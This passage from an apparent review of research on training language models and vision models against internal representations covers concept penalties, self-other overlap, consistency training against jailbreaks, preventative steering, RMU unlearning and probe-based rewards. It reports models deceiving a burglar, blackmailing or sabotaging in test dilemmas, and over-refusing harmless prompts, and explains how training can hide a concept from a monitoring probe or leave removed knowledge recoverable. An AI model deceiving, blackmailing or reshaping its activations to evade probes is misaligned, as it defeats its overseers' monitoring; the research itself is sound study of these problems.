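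Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) had already used the gradient version in *From Hope to Safety* to make image classifiers ignore artefacts such as a timestamp in the corner of a photograph. They froze every layer up to the penalised one, so the artefact's direction could not move. Fel and colleagues also ran experiments in which those layers kept training, which is the only setup where the concept can move.

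### Birds that always match their background

The main test uses the bird photographs described earlier. Every training bird is on the background that matches its kind, which makes this an especially hard case. In a small simulated problem, *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026) found that longer training moved a model towards the intended solution when the confounding strength was 0.95 or lower, but made it rely more on the shortcut when the strength was 1. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proved a related result for a two-layer network. The intended feature is whether two inputs have the same sign, and it competes with a simpler linear shortcut. When the shortcut's correlation with the label is as strong as possible, the network always learns the shortcut instead of the intended feature.

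Fel and colleagues estimated the background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. They then trained a classifier on top of DINOv2, with the encoder either frozen or trained as well. When they also trained the encoder, penalties at the last layer raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the classifier did worst) from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%.

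| Setting | Worst-group accuracy with the penalties | Original background probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder frozen, penalty at the last layer | Above 94% | As accurate as before |
| Encoder trained, penalty at the last layer | 93% to 97.7% | Near 1.0 for the gradient and noise penalties, towards chance for the most accurate ones |
| Encoder trained, penalty at block 9 | 85.9% to 93.8% | 0.98 to 1.0 |

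The results average only three seeds, but the gain is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. The model is fairly small, with 384 numbers in its final activation compared with 3,072 in Phi-3-Mini.

The training labels can't have taught the network to prefer the bird, so that information came from the paired pictures. The 64 birds in those pictures are a kind of counterexample, although the researchers used no labels for them. A simpler way to use the pairs would be to train the network to give both pictures in a pair the same answer. Comparing this method with the original would show how much the internal direction adds.

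The penalty can also apply only in certain contexts. Fel and colleagues trained a readout on a frozen encoder to recognise golf balls by the tee when a tee was visible and by the ball otherwise. In photographs with a tee, masking the tee lowered the "golf ball" score by about 27%, while masking the ball lowered it by about 7%. In photographs without a tee, the readout behaved like another readout trained to rely on the ball. Because the masks change the picture itself, these results are direct evidence about what the readout uses.

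### A good detector can be a poor training direction

The choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty when the encoder was frozen. With the gradient × input penalty at the same strength, the difference-of-means direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, and a logistic probe's direction, fitted on the same balanced images, gave about 80%.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is background + brightness, where background is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the second is brightness alone. Changing the background from land to water moves the activation by (2, 0), so the difference of means points along (1, 0). The best detector has direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the brightness and leaves the background exactly.

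Suppose training penalises the slope of a linear output with weights w₁ and w₂. Along (1, −1), the slope is w₁ − w₂, up to a constant, so it is zero whenever the weights are equal. But with both weights at 1, the output is background + 2 × brightness, which still depends fully on the background. Along (1, 0), the slope is w₁, and setting it to zero leaves only brightness in the output.

In general, the best linear detector points along Σ⁻¹v, where v is the direction in which the concept moves the activation and Σ is the covariance of the activations. The detector turns away from directions in which the activation varies for other reasons, which is also how the probes of Emneby and colleagues came to point along directions that hardly vary. Fel and colleagues tested a range of directions between the two, each chosen to maximise

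(squared correlation with the concept) × (variance along the direction)^γ

At γ = 0 this gives the best linear detector, and at γ = 1 it gives the difference of means. Worst-group accuracy was only 61% to 63% at γ = 0. It levelled off for γ between 1 and 2, then fell at higher values as the direction increasingly reflected whatever varied most in the photographs.

Dreyer and colleagues had found the same problem by adding artefacts to images and measuring how the activations changed. Directions from fitted classifiers had a cosine similarity of less than 0.6 with the average change. A direction computed from the correlation between activations and labels had a similarity of over 0.9. For yes-or-no labels, this direction is parallel to the difference between the two classes' mean activations.

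A difference of means isolates a concept well only when the two groups being compared differ in little else. Photographs of the same bird on two backgrounds meet that condition unusually well.

### Chest X-rays

Medical images seldom come in such pairs. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A classifier can therefore learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Fel and colleagues built a training set of 1,152 X-rays, half with both a pneumothorax and drain and half with neither, and trained a linear readout on a frozen medical encoder.

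The readout's worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% when trained on balanced data. Penalising reliance on the drain direction closed most of this gap, as did erasing that direction from the activations. But guessing would be right half the time in every group, so even 56.0% is poor. The penalty removed the shortcut without producing a useful detector of collapsed lungs. Each test group contained only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

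The researchers then tried to find the shortcut automatically using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model scored how likely each of 120 features was to be irrelevant to the disease, based on the X-rays that activated it most strongly. Penalising up to eight directions built from the features that scored highly matched or beat the balanced figure in several cases, perhaps because drains vary in position or because the language model also found other cues, such as electrode leads and image borders.

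This process relied on already knowing about the drains. One of the two prompts told the language model about them. The researchers also used drain labels to balance the 600 images from which they built the directions, and they chose their settings by accuracy on a validation set with 25 patients for each combination of disease and drain. Someone who did not already suspect drains would have neither the balanced images nor that validation set. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) separately supports the general idea. Its method finds directions for spurious features in frozen vision models without labels for those features, and suppressing those directions substantially improved worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs and on a set of celebrity faces.

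An independent comparison suggests that tuning is an obstacle. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) retested several correction methods, including the penalty of Dreyer and colleagues, with little data and very strong shortcuts. Few counterexamples were available for validation, which made choosing settings unreliable for many methods. Methods that use explanations of the model generally beat those that don't. A method that adds edited images to the training data was more consistent than the penalty and the other methods tested.

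### The concept moves to a new direction

In the X-ray experiment the encoder was frozen, so its representation of the drain stayed fixed. When the encoder trains too, its representation of the background can change. Fel and colleagues trained the encoder while keeping the bird penalty fixed on the original background direction. Worst-group accuracy rose, but the current difference of means drifted away from the original one. The readout had stopped responding to the original direction, and the encoder was representing the background along a different one.

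Their explanation comes from a simple network with two linear layers. They studied an extreme version of the penalty, a projection that removes the concept's direction from the activation. Suppose the inputs c and u are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct answer is c + u, and u is the unwanted concept. At first, hidden unit 1 holds c, hidden unit 2 holds u, and the output is their sum.

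After the projection removes unit 2, the output is c and the error is c − (c + u) = −u. With a loss of half the squared error, there are two slopes to compare:

- The weight that carries u into unit 2 has a slope of zero, because nothing after the projection receives unit 2. The old copy of the concept stays as it is.
- The weight that carries u into unit 1 has a slope equal to the average of error × output weight × u, which is the average of −u × 1 × u, or −1. A gradient step of size 0.1 raises this weight from 0 to 0.1.

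Unit 1 now holds c + 0.1u, and the concept is back in the output after one step. In general, if W is the first layer's weight matrix and w lists the output weights, the column of W that reads u changes by

−(step size) × Pw × average of (error × u)

where P is the projection, so Pw is the part of the output weights that survives it. Nothing in this expression depends on how carefully the engineer removed the concept. The concept returns because the error correlates with it, and it returns along a direction that the output already reads. In a residual network, where each block adds its result to a shared activation, every block before the projection receives a similar push.

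Training pushes the network back toward using the concept only while the error correlates with it. In the bird data, the kind of bird is enough to fit every training label, so once the readout uses it, there is little pressure to use the background again. In the toy problem, the correct answer depends on u, so a network trained to convergence goes back to relying on u completely.

Stopping training early can help if c partly predicts u. When their correlation is 0.95, the linear network at one point has reversed about 98% of the increase in loss caused by the projection but regained only 53% of its reliance on u. If c and u were uncorrelated, reversing the same share of the increase would restore about 86% of the reliance. Choosing when to stop would be harder in a real network.

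### What refreshing the direction fixes and what it breaks

The obvious remedy is to recompute the difference of means during training, so that the penalty follows the concept. The main bird experiments did this every 100 steps. With the gradient × input penalty and a refresh every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first refresh and stayed there. With a refresh every 5,000 steps, reliance on the background grew back between refreshes. This comparison, run with ten seeds, suggests that the right interval depends on how fast the encoder learns.

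Refreshing can also damage the intended feature, because the concept tends to return along a direction that the output already uses. Suppose the two-unit network, with both output weights kept at 1 for simplicity, trains until unit 1 holds c + u while unit 2 still holds u. Changing u now moves both units equally, so a refreshed projection removes the direction (1, 1). This leaves c/2 in unit 1 and −c/2 in unit 2, which the output adds to get zero for every input. The units still contain information about c, but the network has to relearn how to use it.

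Something similar happened in a small nonlinear network, where refreshing the projection every 20, 50 or 100 steps cut accuracy to about 50% just after each refresh, although 65.2% was possible without the concept. In the bird experiments, when the researchers refitted an eraser at every step, the cosine similarity between the background and bird directions rose from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2 and from 0.14 to 0.44 in ResNet-50, an older image classifier. As the two directions become more aligned, removing the background direction also removes more of the bird direction.

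### The concept fades from the layer

The second outcome, erasure, depends on the form of the penalty. The gradient × input penalty is a squared product, so it reaches zero if either factor does. In the earlier example, the slope was 0.5 and the activation was 2 units along v. Training can reduce the slope by making the readout ignore the background, or reduce the activation along v by making the encoder stop representing the background. The background remains available to a monitor only in the first case.

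The gradient penalty depends only on the readout's slope. In a readout made of ReLU layers, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, a small change in the activation normally leaves the slope unchanged, so the penalty does not directly train the encoder to stop representing the background. The readouts in the bird experiment used a smoother function, so this holds only approximately there, but the results are consistent with it. The average activations for land and water backgrounds stayed apart with the gradient penalty, but merged for each kind of bird with gradient × input and regular refreshes.

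"Erasure" overstates what happened. In a longer analysis of DINOv2, the original probe fell to near chance, but newly fitted probes, both linear and nonlinear, fell only from an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.84. In ResNet-50, the background remained easy to decode throughout.

Fel and colleagues controlled which outcome they got by scaling the part of the gradient that passes through the second factor. The background stayed as readable as after ordinary training until the scale passed a threshold, at which point the original probe suddenly failed. Stronger penalties lowered this threshold. An engineer who wants the concept to stay readable can block that part of the gradient completely.

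### The concept survives in a nonlinear code

A concept can also become undetectable to any linear probe while the network keeps using it. Suppose an activation has two numbers. For water backgrounds it is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), equally often, and for land it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), also equally often. Both groups have mean (0, 0), and no weighted sum of the two numbers can rank water above land better than chance. But the groups have different covariances, because the two numbers always have the same sign for water and opposite signs for land.

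One more layer can recover the background. The sum ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b), where a and b are the two numbers, is 2 for water and 0 for land.

Fel and colleagues found a code like this in DINOv2 when they applied LEACE at block 9. LEACE makes the average activations equal with and without a concept, in this case the background. The original probe's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a refitted linear probe scored 0.59, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

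The paper lists this among the ways a concept can escape a penalty, but in the bird experiments it resulted from linear erasure. The original probe still worked after every reliance penalty at block 9. In the DINOv2 runs where gradient × input made the background fade, a nonlinear probe was at most 0.02 better than a linear one.

Refreshing a projection frequently can make a network depend on such a code. In the small nonlinear network, the best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the unwanted concept and 65.2% without it. When the researchers refreshed the projection at least every ten steps, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the variation in the concept, but a nonlinear probe explained 99%. Accuracy just after a fresh projection was 80%, so the network was still using the concept almost fully.

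The network can use the nonlinear code only if a later layer can decode it. When the nonlinear block after the projection was removed, the concept was still encoded nonlinearly, but accuracy fell to 50%. Even an untrained network contains a weak version of the code, because any ReLU unit that receives two features produces something like their product. During training, the code gets stronger and the next block learns to decode it. This takes longer than rebuilding a linear copy, because neither change helps much without the other.

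It isn't clear how often is too often to refresh. These figures come from one random seed, in which refreshing every 20 steps produced a linear copy. In a second version of the experiment, the same interval produced the nonlinear code in all five seeds. The threshold for a large model is unknown.

### Telling the outcomes apart

Three probes at the penalised layer, each with more freedom than the last, separate the clearest cases:

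| Where the concept is | Original probe | Refitted linear probe | Refitted nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along its old direction | Works | Works | Works |
| Along a new linear direction | Weakens or fails | Works | Works |
| In a nonlinear code | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Erased from the layer | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Real results may not match any single row. The original probe can also keep working after the difference of means has changed direction, since a probe can detect a concept without using the direction along which the concept moves the activation. When the researchers refitted LEACE at every step, the original background direction, tested on activations from before the erasure, kept an AUROC above 0.94 in both networks. By then, the new difference of means in ResNet-50 had a component perpendicular to the old one that was more than half its total length.

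If all three probes fail to detect the concept at the last layer, the readout probably can't use it either, provided the nonlinear probe is at least as powerful as the readout. The same result at an earlier layer is weaker evidence, because later layers could still recover the concept from a more complicated encoding or from the activations of other tokens.

As with the two résumé screeners, none of these probes can show whether the network relies on the concept. In the toy network, Fel and colleagues could determine this by comparing accuracy after a fresh projection with the best accuracy possible without the concept. That best accuracy is unknown for real photographs, so the practical test is to put the same bird on a different background and see whether the network's answer changes.

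## Does setting targets for a language model's hidden states make it behave better in new situations?

In the bird and X-ray experiments, the output was a single score and the unwanted concept was easy to label. A language model can flatter or deceive in many ways, so engineers want training on a few cases to change its behaviour in others. One hope is that setting targets for the hidden states will change behaviour more generally than setting targets for the answers. Several methods set such targets directly, without using a detector's score as a reward or penalty.

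### Making "you" and "Bob" look alike

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took their idea from research on empathy, which links altruism to brain responses that overlap for one's own distress and other people's. Their training prompts come in pairs. In one version, "you" plan to steal an item and have to suggest a room to yourself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and you have to suggest a room to Bob. The loss is

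self-other loss = mean squared difference between a(self prompt) and a(other prompt)

where a is the output of the attention step at one chosen layer, such as layer 19 in Mistral-7B. The language-model version has no task loss.

In the main test, the model plays a character who shares a house with a burglar. The character wants an expensive object for itself and knows which of two rooms holds it. When the burglar asks where the object is, the model's answer counts as deceptive if it recommends the room with the cheap object. The researchers also reworded this scenario in seven ways and wrote two new stories. The table gives the rate of deceptive answers before and after training.

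| Scenario | Mistral, 7B | Gemma 2, 27B | CalmeRys, 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 2.7% |
| Seven rewordings (mean) | 56.7% → 12.4% | 98.4% → 9.9% | 100% → 0.8% |
| Treasure hunt | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |
| Escape room | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |

Telling the models to be honest had almost no effect in the burglar scenario. Training slightly lowered the two larger models' scores on a general conversation test, from 8.8 to 8.4 and from 9.0 to 8.5.

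### Honesty or a simpler rule?

The effect carried over to new stories in the larger models, but in all of these scenarios the honest answer gives the location of something valuable. A model could pass by naming that location no matter who asks, and still lie about other things, such as its own actions. The burglar template also mentions the expensive object second every time, so a model that had learned to name the second room would count as honest. Reversing the order, or having Bob ask about the cheap object, would help rule out these explanations.

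The activation measurements are inconclusive. The average distance between self and other activations in one type of layer fell by 27% in Mistral and 47% in CalmeRys. It didn't change in Gemma, although Gemma's deception fell by 91 points. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured Gemma's attention layers and found that the distance there fell from 11 to 7.7. All three models could still say where Bob believed an object was, with 95% to 100% accuracy. This ability makes them more useful, but it also means they kept the knowledge that deception requires. The study didn't train any model on honest answers for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the overlap target does more than ordinary training would.

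A second experiment suggests how a network might minimize this loss without becoming honest. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent follows the blue one. The researchers first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red agent to the wrong landmark. They then trained the blue agent to have the same activations whether the red agent was out of range or nearby. It began to behave much like an agent that never had a reason to deceive, even though the reward for deception was still in place. But an agent with identical activations in both cases can't react to the red agent, and so can't lure it anywhere. The loss may have taught the blue agent to ignore the red one.

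### Matching the plain version of a prompt

Ignoring something can also be the goal. Models often answer a question correctly until the user favours a wrong answer, or refuse a dangerous request until someone wraps it in a role-play, a trick known as a jailbreak. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to process the altered prompt as they had processed the plain one. The loss is

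consistency loss = average of ‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

where h₀ is the activation of the model before training. The average covers every layer, but only the final stretch of tokens that the two prompts share, because matching all the tokens caused erratic behaviour.

The researchers first tested whether matching the target activations would improve the model's behavior. In Gemma 2 2B, they overwrote the altered prompt's activations with the plain prompt's at every layer and token. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Overwriting a single layer gave 65%. After training, the model resisted 64% of the time without any overwriting, about two-fifths of the improvement from overwriting every layer.

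The paper also tests a version that matches outputs instead of activations. The model answers the plain prompt and is then trained to give the same answer to the altered prompt. The table compares the two methods on new exam questions with a wrong suggestion added, and on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests that the researchers combined with both familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks. Each cell gives the figures before training, after matching activations and after matching outputs.

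| Model | Wrong suggestions resisted | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 64.0 / 61.7% | 54.4 / 16.9 / 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 82.4 / 80.0% | 71.3 / 13.5 / 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 73.3 / 74.0% | 88.8 / 72.4 / 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 80.1 / 79.5% | 76.4 / 56.3 / 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 86.7 / 89.2% | 67.8 / 52.2 / 2.9% |

Matching activations and matching outputs worked about equally well against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the Gemma models. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most capable of the five models, matching activations made no clear difference to sycophancy and lowered accuracy on ordinary exam questions from 90.3% to 87.8%. Matching outputs worked far better against jailbreaks in every model.

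Matching outputs also made models refuse harmless requests more often. After this training, Gemini answered 75.5% of prompts that look dangerous but aren't, compared with 88.3% after matching activations and about 94% before training. These figures come from only 191 prompts, and Irpan and colleagues attribute part of the drop to how they chose their settings.

One reason matching activations stops fewer jailbreaks may be that the loss covers neither the jailbreak text nor the model's answer. While writing the answer, the model can still attend directly to the jailbreak, much as the latent reasoning models could still attend to the original image.

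Output training and activation training also changed the network differently. In Gemma 3 4B, output training reduced sycophancy but moved the activations for the plain and altered prompts further apart. Activation training moved them closer together but barely reduced the output loss. Making the activations similar is therefore one way to reduce sycophancy, but not a necessary one. Training Gemini on both losses stopped about as many jailbreaks as training on outputs alone, perhaps because the activation loss had a very small weight.

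Both versions train the model to copy whatever it does on the plain prompt, so Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak examples in which the model refused the plain request. This filtering matters because consistency training can worsen misalignment a model already has, according to a finding by Africa and Mani cited in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026).

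### Supplying a trait so that the weights don't learn it

Training data sometimes teach a model an unwanted trait. Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, deals with this by adding a vector for the trait to the model's activations during training and no longer adding it afterwards.

The added vector is the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of answers. To get an "evil" vector, researchers instruct the model to be evil for one set and helpful for the other, as *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) explains. They call the result a persona vector.

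Adding a vector for a bad trait during training can keep the model from learning that trait, as a small example shows. Suppose a value of 3 along the flattery direction fits the training answers best, and the model starts at 0. Let b be the value the weights produce and c the amount the engineers add. The loss is (b + c − 3)², and its slope with respect to b is 2(b + c − 3). In ordinary training c is 0, so b rises to 3. If c is 3, the slope is zero from the start and b stays at 0, so the model flatters no more than before once the engineers remove the vector. If c is 1, b rises to 2.

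Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, call this "explaining away" and extend it to training on rewards. When training also penalises departures from the original model, with a strength β, the best possible result is

log-probability after = log-probability before + reward / β + constant

Suppose the reward term adds 2 for a helpful answer and 1 for a flattering one, because raters liked flattery. If steering already adds 1 to flattering answers during training, the weights only need to add the 2 for helpfulness. Splitting the reward this way assumes that the rewarded properties are statistically independent.

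Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea by planting traits such as overconfidence and conflict avoidance in 5% of the training examples for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Steering during preference training substantially reduced the traits, by amounts that varied from trait to trait. Subtracting a trait score from the reward also reduced them substantially, as did inoculation prompting, which needs no access to activations. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, so that the prompt accounts for the trait, and drops the request after training.

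### What the added vector contains

In practice, steering has only partly prevented models from learning unwanted traits from their training data. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic answers or on answers with invented facts (hallucinations). Fine-tuning without steering raised expression of the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows how much of the trait remained with the strongest steering they tried, and how often harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark succeeded with and without steering.

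| Trait and model | Trait expression with steering | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Qwen 7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Sycophancy, Llama 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Hallucination, Qwen 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Hallucination, Llama 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Hallucination, Qwen 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

The hallucination vector changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in refusals came at moderate steering strengths, when all three models still expressed the trait more than 96% of the time. Tang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on invented facts had weakened refusal, and that steering counteracted this. If so, explaining away did work, but mainly for refusal rather than hallucination. A single vector at a single layer probably supplies only part of a trait, along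 with other things that differ between the two sets of answers.

Here the side effect mostly made the models safer, but the result for sycophancy in Llama shows that it can also make them less safe. Tests of general ability would have missed both changes. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, had recommended the method because it preserved general knowledge, but, as Tang and colleagues point out, they didn't test refusal. The results also differed between benchmarks. On another set of unsafe prompts, the larger Qwen model's compliance rate rose from 42% to 59% after sycophancy steering. Each figure comes from one training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

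The trait might also survive in a form that ordinary tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that putting an inoculation prompt back at test time could make models show the unwanted trait more strongly than models trained without the prompt. The corresponding test for preventative steering is to add the persona vector back after training and compare the result with an ordinarily trained model.

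### Removing a direction instead

Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) does the reverse by deleting the directions of unwanted concepts from the activations throughout training. Strengthening the concepts along those directions therefore doesn't reduce the training loss. After training, the engineers stop deleting the directions.

Ablation is the same projection that Fel and colleagues used in their toy network, where the unwanted concept came back along another direction because the correct answers depended on it. Ablation should therefore work better when the model can fit the training data without the concept. If the training answers are flattering, deleting the flattery direction leaves an error that the model can reduce by producing flattery some other way. Preventative steering avoids this error because the added vector already supplies the flattery.

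Ablation has a good chance of reducing emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The model can learn to write insecure code without becoming generally malicious. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that Casademunt and colleagues used ablation to cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models with 24 and 32 billion parameters. This tests generalisation because the misbehaviour appears far from the training data. The same paper reports that inoculation prompting, which needs no access to hidden states, reduced emergent misalignment from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini. Ablation needs that access, as well as a sparse autoencoder and a person to interpret its features for every model.

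Deleting features during training can change a model's behaviour more than deleting them only during generation. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studied a model that had learned to do what its training texts warned against. Setting four related features to zero while the model generated text left the rate of this behaviour at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with those features held at zero reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability. The paper attributes the difference to other features and pathways compensating when the researchers intervened only during generation.

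Deleting a direction can also remove information that the task needs. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore changes the weight gradients instead of the activations. It finds the direction from the weight update, without labels, and removes only the new, unwanted association, so the model can still use the concept where it is relevant.

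### Sending dangerous topics to a random target

Unlearning sets a harder test of persistence, because an engineer who removes dangerous knowledge wants it to stay gone even if someone trains the model further. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method from 2024, pushes the activations for dangerous texts towards a target with no meaning. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives its loss as

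RMU loss = ‖h(dangerous text) − c·u‖² + β ‖h(ordinary text) − h₀(ordinary text)‖²

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activation, u is a random vector of length 1, and c sets the target's length. The term weighted by β keeps everything else as it was. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that RMU can lower scores on a test of hazardous biology knowledge without greatly lowering scores on general exams.

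However, the loss doesn't require the model to forget anything. Like other losses on a single layer, it doesn't train the later layers, so their weights keep whatever knowledge they hold. The earlier layers have to move the activations for dangerous texts to one target and leave those for ordinary texts unchanged, so they must still distinguish the two. The simplest way to meet the loss is a switch that scrambles the activations whenever a dangerous topic comes up. Training that undoes the switch could restore access to the knowledge without teaching it again.

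*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) similarly describes earlier methods of this type as suppressing access to the knowledge. Some of them use random vectors as targets, and another moves the activations for dangerous questions into the region the model uses for unanswerable ones. The paper also reports that the choice of target can bring out side behaviours and even capabilities, so a vector that seems meaningless to engineers may still affect what later layers compute. RMU generally seems to make knowledge hard to reach more than it removes it. Researchers can test for this by training the model briefly on related material and checking whether it recovers the knowledge faster than a model without that knowledge could learn it.

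### How far training on outputs can carry

Training on outputs does not always generalise poorly, which weakens part of the case for hidden targets. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of a set of fictional dilemmas where it acted on its own and had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

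The researchers first trained the model on about 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaves well, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens to about 1%. They then tried training on conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Training on just 3 million tokens of these worked as well as training on the 85 million, even though the assistant never acts in them. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader automated test of alignment.

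The result depended on the quality of the example answers. Claude Sonnet 4 had revised each one to fit Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and without that step misbehaviour was 19%. Detailed descriptions of good reasoning may therefore give a model some of what engineers hope to get from setting targets for its hidden states.

These results aren't directly comparable with those for self-other overlap or steering, because the models, tests and amounts of data all differ. But they show why tests close to the training data can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The burglar scenarios with new names and objects are much closer to their training prompts than taking action is to giving advice.

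Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the improvement lasts by training a smaller model on documents about Claude's intended character, then continuing with reinforcement learning. The model kept its advantage over one that had not been trained on the documents. The reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so this was a less demanding test than training on an unrelated task. Neither Carauleanu and colleagues nor Irpan and colleagues report what happens to their language models when training continues without the activation loss.

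## Can an internal detector's score serve as the training signal?

Engineers can fit a probe that detects an unwanted behaviour and train the model to lower the probe's score, instead of choosing a target for the model's hidden states. The model can lower the score by behaving better, or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects the behaviour. Researchers have tried this on invented facts, toxic replies, sycophancy, cheating and harmful answers. The behaviour often improved, but whether the original probe still worked afterwards depended heavily on how they used the score in training.

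### Two ways to lower a score

Suppose a probe gives each answer a harmfulness score s, and training tries to lower the average score. Simplified to one score per answer, the gradient that Fel and colleagues derive has two terms:

gradient of average score = average of (s × ∇log P) + average of ∇s

Here P is the probability that the model writes that answer, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The first term makes high-scoring answers less likely. The second changes the probe's input activations so that the same text gets a lower score.

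For example, suppose a model writes a harmful answer with probability p = 0.5 and a safe one otherwise. The safe answer scores 1 and the harmful one scores 1 + 2a, where a is how strongly the model encodes harmfulness, currently 1. The average score is 1 + 2ap = 2. Training can reduce this average by lowering p, which makes the model safer, or by lowering a, which leaves the model writing just as many harmful answers. Once a reaches zero, both answers score 1, so the score no longer favors the safe one. If separate weights control p and a, the first term of the gradient changes only p and the second changes only a.

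Engineers can use the score in three ways:

- They can let the gradient pass through the score, which keeps both terms.
- They can treat the score as a fixed reward for the text, like a grade from a judge, which drops the second term. The probe still reads the current model, whose activations may shift as training changes its weights.
- They can have a frozen model read the text and supply the activations. The second term is then exactly zero, because the model in training can't change the frozen model's activations. It can only change what it writes.

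When the detector reads a frozen model's activations, the reward doesn't require the trained model to represent anything in a particular way. The detector is effectively a way to score text with little compute.

### Rewarding corrections of invented facts

Judging whether a claim is true usually takes a web search, which is too slow and expensive to repeat throughout training. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a set of answers once, then trained probes on a frozen copy of Gemma 3 12B to predict its verdicts. Training then works like this:

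1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. Their scores, multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance, are the reward.

Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. The probes also judged corrections better than Gemma did when it was asked to grade them in words. When each method picked the best of 256 attempts, the probes' choices succeeded almost 15 percentage points more often.

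The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but the trained model alone accounts for 10 of those points. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The other 13 came from the corrections themselves, each of which the probes chose as the best of 32 attempts. Goodfire's company summary, *Features as Rewards*, reports that inserting corrections made the rest of the answer 24.9% less prone to hallucination even with the untrained model. Much of the reduction therefore comes from using the probes while the model writes.

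The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer and the original 63.6, so the 10-point improvement doesn't come from making fewer claims. But Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the results, so training could have exploited any consistent mistakes Gemini made. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

### Toxic replies

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a probe's score in two ways to train Gemma 3 1B, a small model without alignment training. In one experiment, the model wrote five replies to each toxic online comment, and the probe's scores determined which reply the model was trained to favor over another. This reduced the share of toxic replies from 23% to 14%, or to 15% with ten probes. Choosing the pairs with a text classifier reduced it to 11%, but that method had an advantage because the same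 classifier measured the final toxicity.

In the other experiment, the model trained on the toxic comments themselves, with the probe's estimate of toxicity added to the loss and the gradient passing through the probe. Toxic replies rose to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty. The test had 100 prompts, so the difference is three replies. All these results come from a single random seed. The two experiments also use different data and training methods, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the gradient.

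### When no single example looks sycophantic

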